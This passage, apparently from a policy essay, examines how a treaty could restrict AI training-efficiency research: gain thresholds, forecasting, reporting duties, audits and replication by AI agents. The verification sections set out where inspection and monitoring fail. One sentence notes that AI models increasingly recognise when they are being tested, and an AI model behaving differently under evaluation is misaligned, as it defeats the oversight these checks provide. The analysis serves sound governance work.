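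The new wording combines three of the structures in the table. "Seeks" concerns intent, "substantial risk" concerns what people could foresee, and "achieves" concerns the result, whatever anyone intended or foresaw. The team that measured 1.4 would be safe under the 2024 standard, but a research ban that copied the 2026 wording would cover its experiment.

Hindsight makes a foresight standard hard to apply, because a surprising result tends to look predictable once people know it. The law could reduce this problem by requiring each team to record a forecast of the gain before a training run, perhaps made by a designated AI model. A dated forecast of 1.02 would be good evidence that nobody anticipated a gain of 1.4.

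The standard also needs to apply to whole programmes of research. Suppose one routine experiment in 500 produces a gain above the threshold, and a company's AI agents run 5,000 a year. Nobody could reasonably anticipate a restricted gain from any particular experiment, but the company should expect about ten a year, and the chance of getting none is less than 1 in 20,000. If the standard applied only to single experiments, the company could search for restricted methods all year and claim that it found each one by accident.

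### How well anyone can predict a gain

Licensing research by its predicted effect depends on accurate forecasts, and human experts have done poorly in the most direct test. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 specialists in language processing which of two research ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, about as good as guessing. Even the best expert on each topic, picked after the scores were known, gave an accuracy of only 60%. With 45 pairs, the majority's true accuracy could be between about 34% and 64%, and only one of the five topics concerned efficiency, so this is weak evidence about training methods in particular.

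The same researchers trained a version of GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and let it look up papers. It was right on 64.4% of the experts' pairs and on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs. Without that training, leading models of the time did no better than chance.

Newer models are better at predicting results. Bansal and colleagues gave five of them the code, the current score and the proposed change for each of 269 ideas. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of the ideas, and its predictions shared about half of their variance with the results (an *R*² of 0.49). But all five models underestimated large effects. When an idea improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average.

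That bias matters a great deal for a threshold. If the same shrinkage applied to the logarithm of a compute-equivalent gain, a method with a true gain of 1.3 would get an average forecast of about 1.17 and receive a licence. To compensate, the regulator would have to refuse anything with a forecast above about 1.12. The experiments used small competition problems and were each run once, so the correction for language model training could be quite different.

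Records of past experiments help models predict gains more than using a better model does. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 2,653 experiments, which had taken about 172,000 hours on H100 chips, and asked models to predict the gain from changes to training and inference. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured gains, where 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no relation.

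| Records available to the model | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| From the same research setting (five settings) | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Only from other settings (five pre-training settings) | 0.63 | 0.73 |

In one setting, the weakest of 13 models ranked ideas better when given past records than the strongest did without them. A regulator with access to every company's experiments could therefore probably forecast better than any single applicant. This weakens Shavell's main worry about regulation, that officials know too little.

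Forecasts based on the records can also be wrong. A simple statistical method predicted that a variant of the Muon optimiser would improve a small model called Nanochat, because similar changes had helped elsewhere. The variant made Nanochat worse, because Nanochat's recipe already used Muon. A forecast needs to specify the baseline as carefully as a measurement does.

Even with a good ranking, a regulator can't tell which methods exceed 1.2. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) found models unreliable at forecasting absolute results and asked them only to choose the most promising of several candidates. Their choices improved when they could run small pilot experiments first. A licensing body could ask for pilots too, but a pilot is a smaller version of the experiment that needs the licence, and it can miss gains that appear only at scale.

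Licensing is harder still because large gains are rare. Suppose researchers submit 1,000 proposals a year, 20 of which would produce gains above the threshold, and the regulator correctly classifies 80% of the proposals in each group. It would refuse 16 of the 20 above the threshold and 196 of the 980 below it. More than nine in ten refusals would be mistakes, and the regulator would still license four restricted methods.

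Better forecasts would reduce these errors, but an official forecaster good enough for licensing would be just as useful to someone looking for efficient training methods. When a model chose its experiments, the research agent that Foster and colleagues tested took about 15 hours to reach the performance it usually reached in 24. Refusals would also show which ideas were promising, so a company could submit a hundred variations of an idea and secretly pursue the ones that were refused. The regulator would have to keep the forecaster confidential and limit the number of applications.

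Experts may at least know when a result is unpredictable. In the natural sciences, *SciPredict* (2026) found that experts predicted only about 20% of experimental results correctly, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The AI models in the study were 14% to 26% accurate and showed no such ability to judge which results they could predict. Nobody seems to have tested whether machine learning experts have this ability, but if they do, a panel applying the "reasonably anticipated" standard should be free to answer that it can't tell.

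### Hernandez's case for precursors

In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Katalina Hernandez objects to outcome-based bans over the most extreme form of the same timing problem. She argues that ordinary law can tolerate fuzzy definitions because society survives its mistakes, such as a court confusing murder with manslaughter.

Hernandez wants strict liability for reaching a risky state, whether or not harm follows. European regulators can fine a company for inadequate data security without waiting for a deliberate breach, and American export law punishes anyone who supplies restricted software without a licence, whatever they intended. For AI, she suggests illustrative thresholds on abilities such as autonomous replication or systematic deception. She considers compute caps a blunt proxy. She also wants penalties that companies can't write off as a business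 expense. She roughly estimates that multinationals already get away with about 80% of what tax law is supposed to prevent.

One reader pointed out to Hernandez that most proposed bans already use limits on compute or chips, and she agreed that her claim had been too broad. Another preferred to start with a definition that is too wide and narrow it as knowledge improves, because waiting for a precise definition could take too long.

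In a longer reply, one reader cited the American ban on assault weapons to argue that precise lists can miss their purpose. The ban covered many features that the reader considered largely cosmetic, but did not cover more powerful hunting rifles. The reader wanted a list backed by a general prohibition on any equally dangerous method that the list had missed. Hernandez answered that companies would tell their lawyers to find a way around whatever the treaty said.

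A lawyer in Tokyo offered Japan's tax authority as a counterexample. It keeps the limits of its rules ambiguous and punishes companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith, but it also publishes answers to companies' questions. Hernandez worried that this approach would lead companies to move their most dangerous projects abroad.

Louis Kaplow's *Rules versus Standards* (1992) helps to settle this exchange by distinguishing rules, which set the law's content before people act, from standards, which leave a court to set it afterwards. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they suit frequent conduct, while standards suit rare and varied cases. Laboratories compare training methods all the time, which calls for a rule. The law can also include a general clause against bad faith, which better suits ingenious evasions because they are rarer and harder to list.

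However, a researcher can find out which side of the statute's 1.2 threshold an experiment falls on only by running it. The threshold therefore gives someone deciding whether to run the experiment little more guidance than a standard would.

A measured gain is still a precursor to a dangerous model, in Hernandez's sense. After the unexpected gain of 1.4, the headroom is about 7, so regulators have time to lower the cap or stop publication.

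For the discovery itself, the measured gain is the outcome, and it is complete when the training run ends. Strict liability is reasonable for data security because a company can audit its systems and learn whether they comply before it breaks the law, but a researcher has no way to check the gain in advance.

Before a run, an inspector can check for precursors of a discovery, such as the run's compute, any unfamiliar code, and the number of experiments in an automated search. MIRI's whitelist of techniques relies on this kind of check. Checking precursors solves the timing problem, but they are weak evidence of how large the gain will be, so a law that used them alone would no longer define restricted research by its effect.

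### Fair notice and abandoned work

Legal systems generally require a criminal law to make clear what it forbids. A threshold of 1.2 is exact, but researchers can't know before an experiment whether the result will cross it. Few drivers can measure the alcohol in their blood either, but they can always stay within the drink-driving limit by not drinking, whereas researchers could be sure of complying only by not experimenting.

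In law, a *chilling effect* occurs when people give up lawful work for fear of breaking the law. The new American pathogen policy is an early test of how an effect-based definition influences research. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". Everyone involved in a project, from the researcher to the funding agency, must attest that the project falls outside the prohibited categories before it can receive funding or proceed.

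SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that the wording would complicate the rules. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, reported that researchers find it hard to judge beforehand whether an experiment breaks the policy. The penalties include loss of federal funds and a ban of up to five years on new federal life-science grants. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thought the policy could turn out too loose or too strict.

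In 2025, before the policy was issued, officials suspended 40 projects as possible gain-of-function research. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and the suspensions continue under the new policy. This shows officials applying a broad definition cautiously. Self-censorship by researchers is harder to observe, because nobody can count the proposals they decided not to write.

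The pathogen dispute can't show how AI researchers would behave, and federal grants matter less to AI companies than to biology laboratories. But machine learning researchers would have even less warning than biologists that a rule applied to their work. A virologist who plans to make a virus more transmissible knows what the experiment is for, whereas the team in the example was changing the order of some text.

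MIRI's draft treaty would help by letting researchers ask its Research Controls division where the boundaries of restricted research lie, and by requiring national agencies to keep in touch with people working near those boundaries and explain the categories to them. Under a rule based on measured effects, any answer about a future experiment would be a forecast, and often wrong. A favourable answer should therefore protect the researcher even if the gain turns out to be large, as long as the application was honest and the researcher reports the unexpected gain. The law could give the same protection in advance to broad classes of work that rarely improve training, such as measuring what existing models can do.

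### Stopping, reporting and containing

Since forecasts are poor and liability for results punishes researchers for bad luck, the best default is probably to let them experiment freely but require them to report. Licences could be required only for large automated searches, where a company can expect restricted results even if it can't say which experiment will produce them. Liability could fall on people who knowingly hide or use a restricted method.

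Article IX of MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, requires each country to "establish secure infrastructure for reporting and containment of inadvertent discoveries" that meet the conditions for restricted research. The reports "will be shared with the Research Controls division". *Article IX* of the online treaty draft that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has the same provision in almost the same words.

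The provision puts a duty on governments but doesn't specify what the researcher must do or how quickly. It gives no immunity to people who report themselves, and the clause just before it requires penalties that deter restricted research, with no exception for accidents. Article X of MIRI's draft protects whistleblowers who reveal violations, but it is unclear whether that covers a team that reports its own discovery.

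Immunity alone may not persuade a company to report a method. Suppose the method is worth $2 million to the company, inspectors have a 10% chance of finding it if it is hidden, and the fine for hiding it is $5 million. Reporting costs the company the method, or $2 million. Hiding it costs, on average, a tenth of the method's value plus a tenth of the fine, or $700,000. The fine would have to exceed $18 million for reporting to cost less. A lower fine would be enough if the company were paid for the method. America's Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent, lets the government forbid inventors to disclose or use their inventions and allows the inventors to claim compensation.

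American nuclear law offers a stricter precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment it exists, even if a private company creates it by accident. Scher and colleagues note that nobody has settled whether this is constitutional. The best chance to settle the question came in 1979, when the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. A similar rule for training methods would face the same constitutional challenge and affect far more people.

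Stopping a run early limits what a team learns from it. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed AI models the first 20% of real training runs and asked them to predict the rest. On smooth loss curves, the best model's error was about a third of the error from assuming the loss would stay constant. A laboratory could use such forecasts to halt a run once the predicted loss implied a gain above the threshold. The forecasts were much less accurate for reinforcement learning, whose reward curves are noisy, so this method would miss more unexpected gains there.

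A rough estimate of the gain should probably be enough to trigger the alarm, even before anyone has confirmed it. If the team repeated the run to confirm the gain, it would be continuing the restricted research, and someone outside the team can confirm it instead. A false alarm then delays the work by a few weeks.

For containment, Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing from official procedures for *spillage*, when classified information ends up on the wrong computer. The team would isolate the code and results, list everyone who had seen them, and delete stray copies. Any AI agents that worked on the experiment would need the same treatment, since their logs and shared notes could spread the method to other projects.

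It is harder to stop people from sharing an idea. A reader of Hernandez's essay recalled a physics graduate who asked nuclear experts about one possible technique. They declined to comment and asked him never to mention it again. Such requests rely on goodwill, and the person can infer from them that the idea has some value.

Containment will often be temporary, because a change that was routine for one team will occur to others. If five other companies each have a 20% chance of trying it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 67%. Those companies would have to report their discoveries too, so the regulator could see how often different teams find the same method. If rediscovery is common, continued secrecy achieves little, and the regulator should lower the cap before the method becomes public.

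## Self-certification and third-party replication

The inventor of a new method is normally the first to measure how much it improves capability, because nobody else has the method yet. A legal threshold gives the inventor a reason to want a low figure, whereas scientists mostly check each other's work for figures that are too high. Regulators therefore have to decide how far to trust the inventor's test and who should repeat it.

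### Reversed incentives

Researchers who report large improvements now get citations, job offers and perhaps investors, but under a restriction with a threshold of 1.5, reporting a gain of 1.6 would lead to a ban. Errors in reported gains currently tend towards exaggeration, as in the optimiser claims that Wen and colleagues retested. Under a restriction, they would probably tend towards understatement, even among honest researchers, because researchers tend to look for mistakes when a result disappoints them and stop looking when it pleases them.

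Several safeguards of ordinary science assume the old incentive:

- Reviewers question large claims. They rarely ask the author of a modest claim to prove that the method doesn't work better.
- Significance tests guard against exaggerated gains, but the inventor would now welcome a finding of "no significant gain".
- Other researchers replicate methods that they want to use. Hardly anyone would spend a month on a method that its own inventor calls useless, so an understated gain could stand for years.
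- Published code lets sceptics find errors. If the method might be restricted, publishing the code for checking also publishes the method.

Competition is the safeguard most likely to survive, since a company can gain by showing that a rival's method exceeds the threshold. Insiders would also have a reason to report violations if the law offered them a reward. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme, which offers 10–30% of the sanctions it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010.

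### How MLPerf checks its results

MLPerf, a family of benchmarks from MLCommons (the organisation behind AlgoPerf), compares how fast computer systems train and run AI models. One of its checks already limits algorithmic gains. In the stricter division, entrants have to train the same model in essentially the same way, so that a faster time reflects better chips or software. Dell Technologies' *MLPerf training introduction* describes a checker that compares each entry with reference runs and catches entries whose models learn faster. psyhtest's *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs* reports an entry that failed this check because it reached the target with 16% less training than the average of 20 reference runs, when the limit was about 4%. One proposed solution was to submit new reference runs, which would update the baseline.

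Each entrant must also review at least one rival's submission, and all entrants can see all the code. An objection must cite the offending lines and the rule they break. Entrants get a week to file objections, a week to settle them and a week to fix their code, and the results come out just under four weeks after the deadline. If the review committee can't agree, the entrants vote, and they may vote on their own entries. Under the rules, this is a "balance of interests", since excluding interested parties would rule out most of the reviewers.

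MLCommons can also audit results for systems that run trained models. *MLPerf-Inference Audit Guidelines* (Jiang, 2022) tells the auditor to sign a non-disclosure agreement, connect remotely to the entrant's machine, choose some benchmarks and rerun them. This takes four hours to several days, and the new results should be within 2% of the submitted ones. The auditor can also ask for a small change to the model to check that the system computes its answers rather than looking up stored ones.

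A tolerance of 2% would be too tight for training. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* puts the noise in training times at roughly 2.5% for image tasks and 5% for others, even after the fastest and slowest runs are dropped and the rest averaged.

Peer review works for MLPerf partly because the code becomes public anyway, so entrants lose little when rivals see it a few weeks early. Under a research restriction, rivals would still want to catch each other's violations, but they would learn from every review a method that the regulator might be about to ban.

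### Four arrangements and their costs

Most of the cost of checking a gain is compute. Assume a price of $2 per H100-hour, the rate that Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*, use in a benchmark of paper replication, and chips running at 40% of their peak speed. One run of 10²⁴ FLOP then costs about $1.4 million. A plausible standard test of a new method would consist of:

- 32 tuning trials at 10²¹ FLOP, for $44,000;
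- a ladder of runs at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, with the three runs per arm used earlier, for $463,000.

The total is $507,000 and 11 days on 1,000 H100s. A method close to the threshold would also need three runs at two thirds of the 10²⁴ FLOP cap, which add $2.8 million and 58 days. The matching baseline runs cost about $4.7 million, but the regulator can reuse them until the baseline changes.

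Suppose researchers declare 1,000 methods a year, including any discoveries they are required to report. Of the 1,000, 20 have gains above the threshold and 30 are close enough to it to need the longer test.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost of official tests | Delay for the inventor | Access needed | Who else learns the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed declaration | Almost none | None | The inventor's test report | Nobody |
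| Declaration with a 5% random audit | $30 million | None for most; 11 days or more if audited | Code, data, records and chips at the inventor's site | A few auditors |
| Accredited laboratory | $590 million | 11 days, or 10 weeks for close cases | A full copy of the code and data | The laboratory's staff |
| International body | $590 million, or $1.2 billion if two countries each repeat the test | The same, plus secure transfer and inspection | A full copy, and probably the confidential baseline | Officials from rival countries |

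#### A signed declaration

Under self-certification, the inventor tests the method, reports the capability gain and signs the report. Scher describes a stronger version in which five or more employees from different divisions attest that their organisation is doing no restricted research. The precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires American chief executives to certify their companies' accounts under threat of criminal penalties. Scher considers attestations cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

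A signed declaration shows who is liable for a reported gain, but it doesn't make the measurement more accurate. A hurried test with poor settings can understate the gain even if nobody lies. The declaration should therefore include facts that an auditor can check later, such as the number of tuning trials for each method. MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require companies to disclose when nobody has reviewed a benchmark result, and a regulator should likewise label self-declared gains as unreviewed.

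Few universities could afford to run the standard test before signing a declaration, so most would have to base their declarations on small experiments, which can't rule out a capability gain that appears only at larger scale.

#### A declaration with random audit

The regulator samples the declarations before publication. For each sampled method, an auditor repeats some of the declared runs on the inventor's chips, as in an MLPerf audit, and then runs a new search for settings that work well with the method. The new search is necessary because repeating a weak test exactly would give the same low capability gain.

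A 5% sample is a weak deterrent by itself. If a company makes five false declarations, there is a 77% chance that auditors select none of them. With a 20% sample, the chance falls to 33%, but the yearly cost rises to about $118 million. The regulator could make a small sample more effective by favouring methods with steep curves and inventors with enough compute to exploit a gain, while leaving every declaration some chance of an audit.

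#### Replication by an accredited laboratory

The inventor hands over the code and data, and an outside laboratory runs the whole test. The regulator should assign and pay the laboratory, because laboratories that depended on inventors for business would attract clients by finding small gains.

To check each laboratory, it should also occasionally send a method whose gain it already knows. A laboratory that reports 1.1 for a method with a known gain of 1.6 is underestimating gains, an error no inventor would complain about.

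#### Measurement by an international body

Officials from several countries run the test at a site that none of them controls alone. This offers the best protection against a government that wants its own companies' gains to look small. It also partly restores the incentive to find gains, since American and Chinese inspectors would look hard for them in each other's methods.

The drawback of third-party replication is that inspectors would learn the other side's best methods. The treaty draft from *If Anyone Builds It* would station international auditors in some high-risk organisations and keep as much sensitive information as possible out of their reports, but the auditors would still know what they had seen. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes examining evidence on air-gapped computers, which have no connection to outside networks. If software ran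 the test there and only the verdict left the site, inspectors would need to see much less.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI development and deployment. Research is harder to verify because many important methods came from experiments too small for those rules to cover.

### What existing proposals can establish about a gain

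Scher's paper of June 2026 asks how governments could check compliance with a research ban, especially within countries that have signed the agreement. It considers secret state projects, established AI companies, and academics or other researchers with few resources. Its 28 mechanisms fall into four groups:

- 8 for covert projects, including interviews, search warrants and sting operations;
- 12 for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, including resident auditors and reviews before publication;
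- 5 for declared chips, including a review of training code for new methods;
- 3 to stop methods, data and capable AI systems from spreading.

Scher notes that five of the 28, such as educating researchers about the rules, aren't verification in the usual sense.

The paper deliberately leaves open which research to prohibit, so its list of mechanisms is useful for almost any treaty. But how useful each mechanism is depends heavily on how the treaty defines the prohibited research. The table applies five of the mechanisms to a ban on gains above 1.5.

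| Mechanism | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attestations | Who vouches for the declared gain | Whether the figure is right |
| Records disclosed on request | Which runs and settings the company recorded | Runs missing from the records |
| AI-assisted code review | That a method is new | How much compute it saves |
| Review before publication | What the inventor found, before it spreads | Gains that need another technique or a larger scale |
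| Tests of finished models | That capability rose more than expected | Which work caused the rise |

Tests of finished models come closest to an effect-based definition. But Scher warns that they can only show a need for further investigation, partly because AI models increasingly recognise tests and because researchers can't predict well how compute, data and methods affect capability. Secret data centres are the hardest problem on Scher's list, and no mechanism can measure a capability gain in one until someone finds it.

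#### Rerunning declared workloads

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would have inspectors check how monitored chips are used, partly by rerunning workloads the operator has declared. "A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification" describes a possible system in which taps on the data centre's network capture evidence, the operator commits to its records in advance, and inspectors rerun a random sample of the recorded work. Repeating 1% of a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would cost only about $14,000.

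If the results match, apart from rounding differences, the inspectors can be fairly confident that the operator ran the declared code on the declared data. Together with the final model's loss, this gives one trustworthy point on the new method's curve. Measuring a gain also requires a baseline and a fair search for settings, which rerunning can check only if the operator declared those runs too. Rerunning also can't detect a better result that the company obtained on chips outside the monitoring system.

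#### Auditors' estimates of returns

The AI Futures Project suggests relying on the expert judgement of outside auditors as an alternative to making companies publish their required safety research. The auditors would confirm that the work is about safety and estimate what the company would gain from building any capability insights into its frontier models. Regulators would then adjust the minimum share of compute for safety research according to the size of that gain.

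Such an estimate could cover benefits that a standard test misses. An auditor with access to the company's secret recipe might see that a technique with a measured gain of 1.0 would work well with another one already in use, or that it would make the finished model cheaper to run. But the estimate is a forecast about one company's models, so it can't replace a CEG over the legal baseline. Experts have a poor record of predicting which research ideas will work, so these estimates should probably be used to choose which methods to test, not to decide whether a method is lawful.

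### Replication by AI agents

AI agents can now do much of the work that made replication slow. In *PaperBench*, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025, agents try to replicate 20 machine learning papers without the authors' code and get partial credit for each step. The best agent initially scored 21%. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* lists Kimi K2.5 at 63.5%, and Qwen3.8-Max scored 93.0%, according to noze's *Qwen3.8-Max* (2026). On CORE-Bench, where agents only have to rerun the authors' released code, recent models score close to the maximum.

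*RECLAIM* is stricter. Salunkhe and colleagues chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and selected one numerical result from each. An agent succeeds only if it reproduces that number, within a tolerance, from an experiment it ran itself.

| What the paper's authors released | Success rate of the best agent |
|---|---|
| Code, data and trained model | 41% |
| Code and data | 27% |
| Data but no code | 15% |

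The middle row is closest to a regulator's position, because a regulator can be given the legal power to demand code and data but still has to train the models. At that level the best agent got at least a partial result on about 70% of the papers. In one long human effort, people reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the authors' code. Salunkhe and colleagues tested four fairly small or inexpensive models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Muse Spark 1.2, so the strongest agents available now would probably do better. The failed attempts used only 29% of their compute budget on average, so a lack of compute wasn't usually the problem.

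Replication results also depend on the type of paper. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026), all twelve runs on four papers about modelling physical systems met the study's standard for completion, which required evidence outside the agent's final message.

*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* comes closest to replicating a compute-equivalent gain. In 2025, agents based on R1 and o3-mini usually couldn't match the human speed-ups, even when the researchers described the exact code changes to them. That result is out of date, since AI-led work set an actual speedrun record in June 2026.

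These tests all start from a published result, usually an impressive one, so an agent that makes a mistake tends to fall short and fail. But when the declared gain is only 1.1, an agent that builds the method badly will also measure a small gain, and so seem to confirm the declaration. The most common error in *RECLAIM*, in 63 of 400 runs, was to write the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A regulator should therefore test its agents on methods with known gains above the threshold, as it would test a laboratory. If the agents miss 30% of those, the regulator should expect to miss about six of the year's 20 restricted methods.

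### Whether to test every method

Automation greatly reduces the labour in replication. For *PaperBench*, an AI judge cut the cost of grading one paper from thousands of dollars to $66, according to The Decoder's *AI struggles to match human researchers in paper replication test*. But labour is a small part of the cost of measuring a gain near the cap, because the standard test takes over 250,000 H100-hours. If people charged $20,000 to replicate and grade each method, replacing them entirely would save about 4% of the total. *RECLAIM*, by comparison, limits each paper to 96 H100-hours, or $192.

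Testing every method on small models is affordable. A hundred runs at 10¹⁹ FLOP cost about $1,400, so testing 1,000 methods a year with a hundred runs each would cost $1.4 million. These tests would catch methods with large gains at every scale but miss cases like the Chinchilla balance.

Pooling could make larger tests cheaper. The regulator would combine eight methods in one recipe and test them separately only if the combination had a large gain. If 2% of methods exceed the threshold, pooling takes about 27% as many tests as testing every method separately, which cuts the cost of the standard test for 1,000 methods from $507 million to about $139 million. However, the methods have to be compatible, and one that lowers performance could hide another's gain. AI agents may also invent enough new methods to cancel the savings, since ten times as many declarations would cost ten times as much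 to test.

Replication also makes more copies of a restricted method, because the AI agent replicating it has to read the description, write working code and keep logs that other people can check. If the agent runs on a commercial model, the regulator would be sending the method to an AI company that could use it. Open-weight models avoid this, because the regulator can run them on its own sealed computers. One example is Qwen3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model whose weights Qwen released on 12 August 2026.

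Outsiders can download the same weights. An agent that can replicate a paper without its code can also turn a leaked description into a working method, so withholding only the code would no longer protect a restricted method well.

Full replication of every method would also collect all the restricted ones in a few places. If each of the year's 20 restricted methods had a gain of exactly 1.5 and the gains multiplied, anyone who stole the files could train models more than 3,000 times as efficiently. In practice the gains would overlap and the total would be smaller, but 12 methods without overlap would be enough to use up a headroom of 100. Screening every method on small models at the inventor's own site, and fully replicating only suspicious cases and a random sample, is probably better. With a 5% sample, the regulator would receive about one of the 20 each year, and it could delete its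 copy after the verdict and any appeal.
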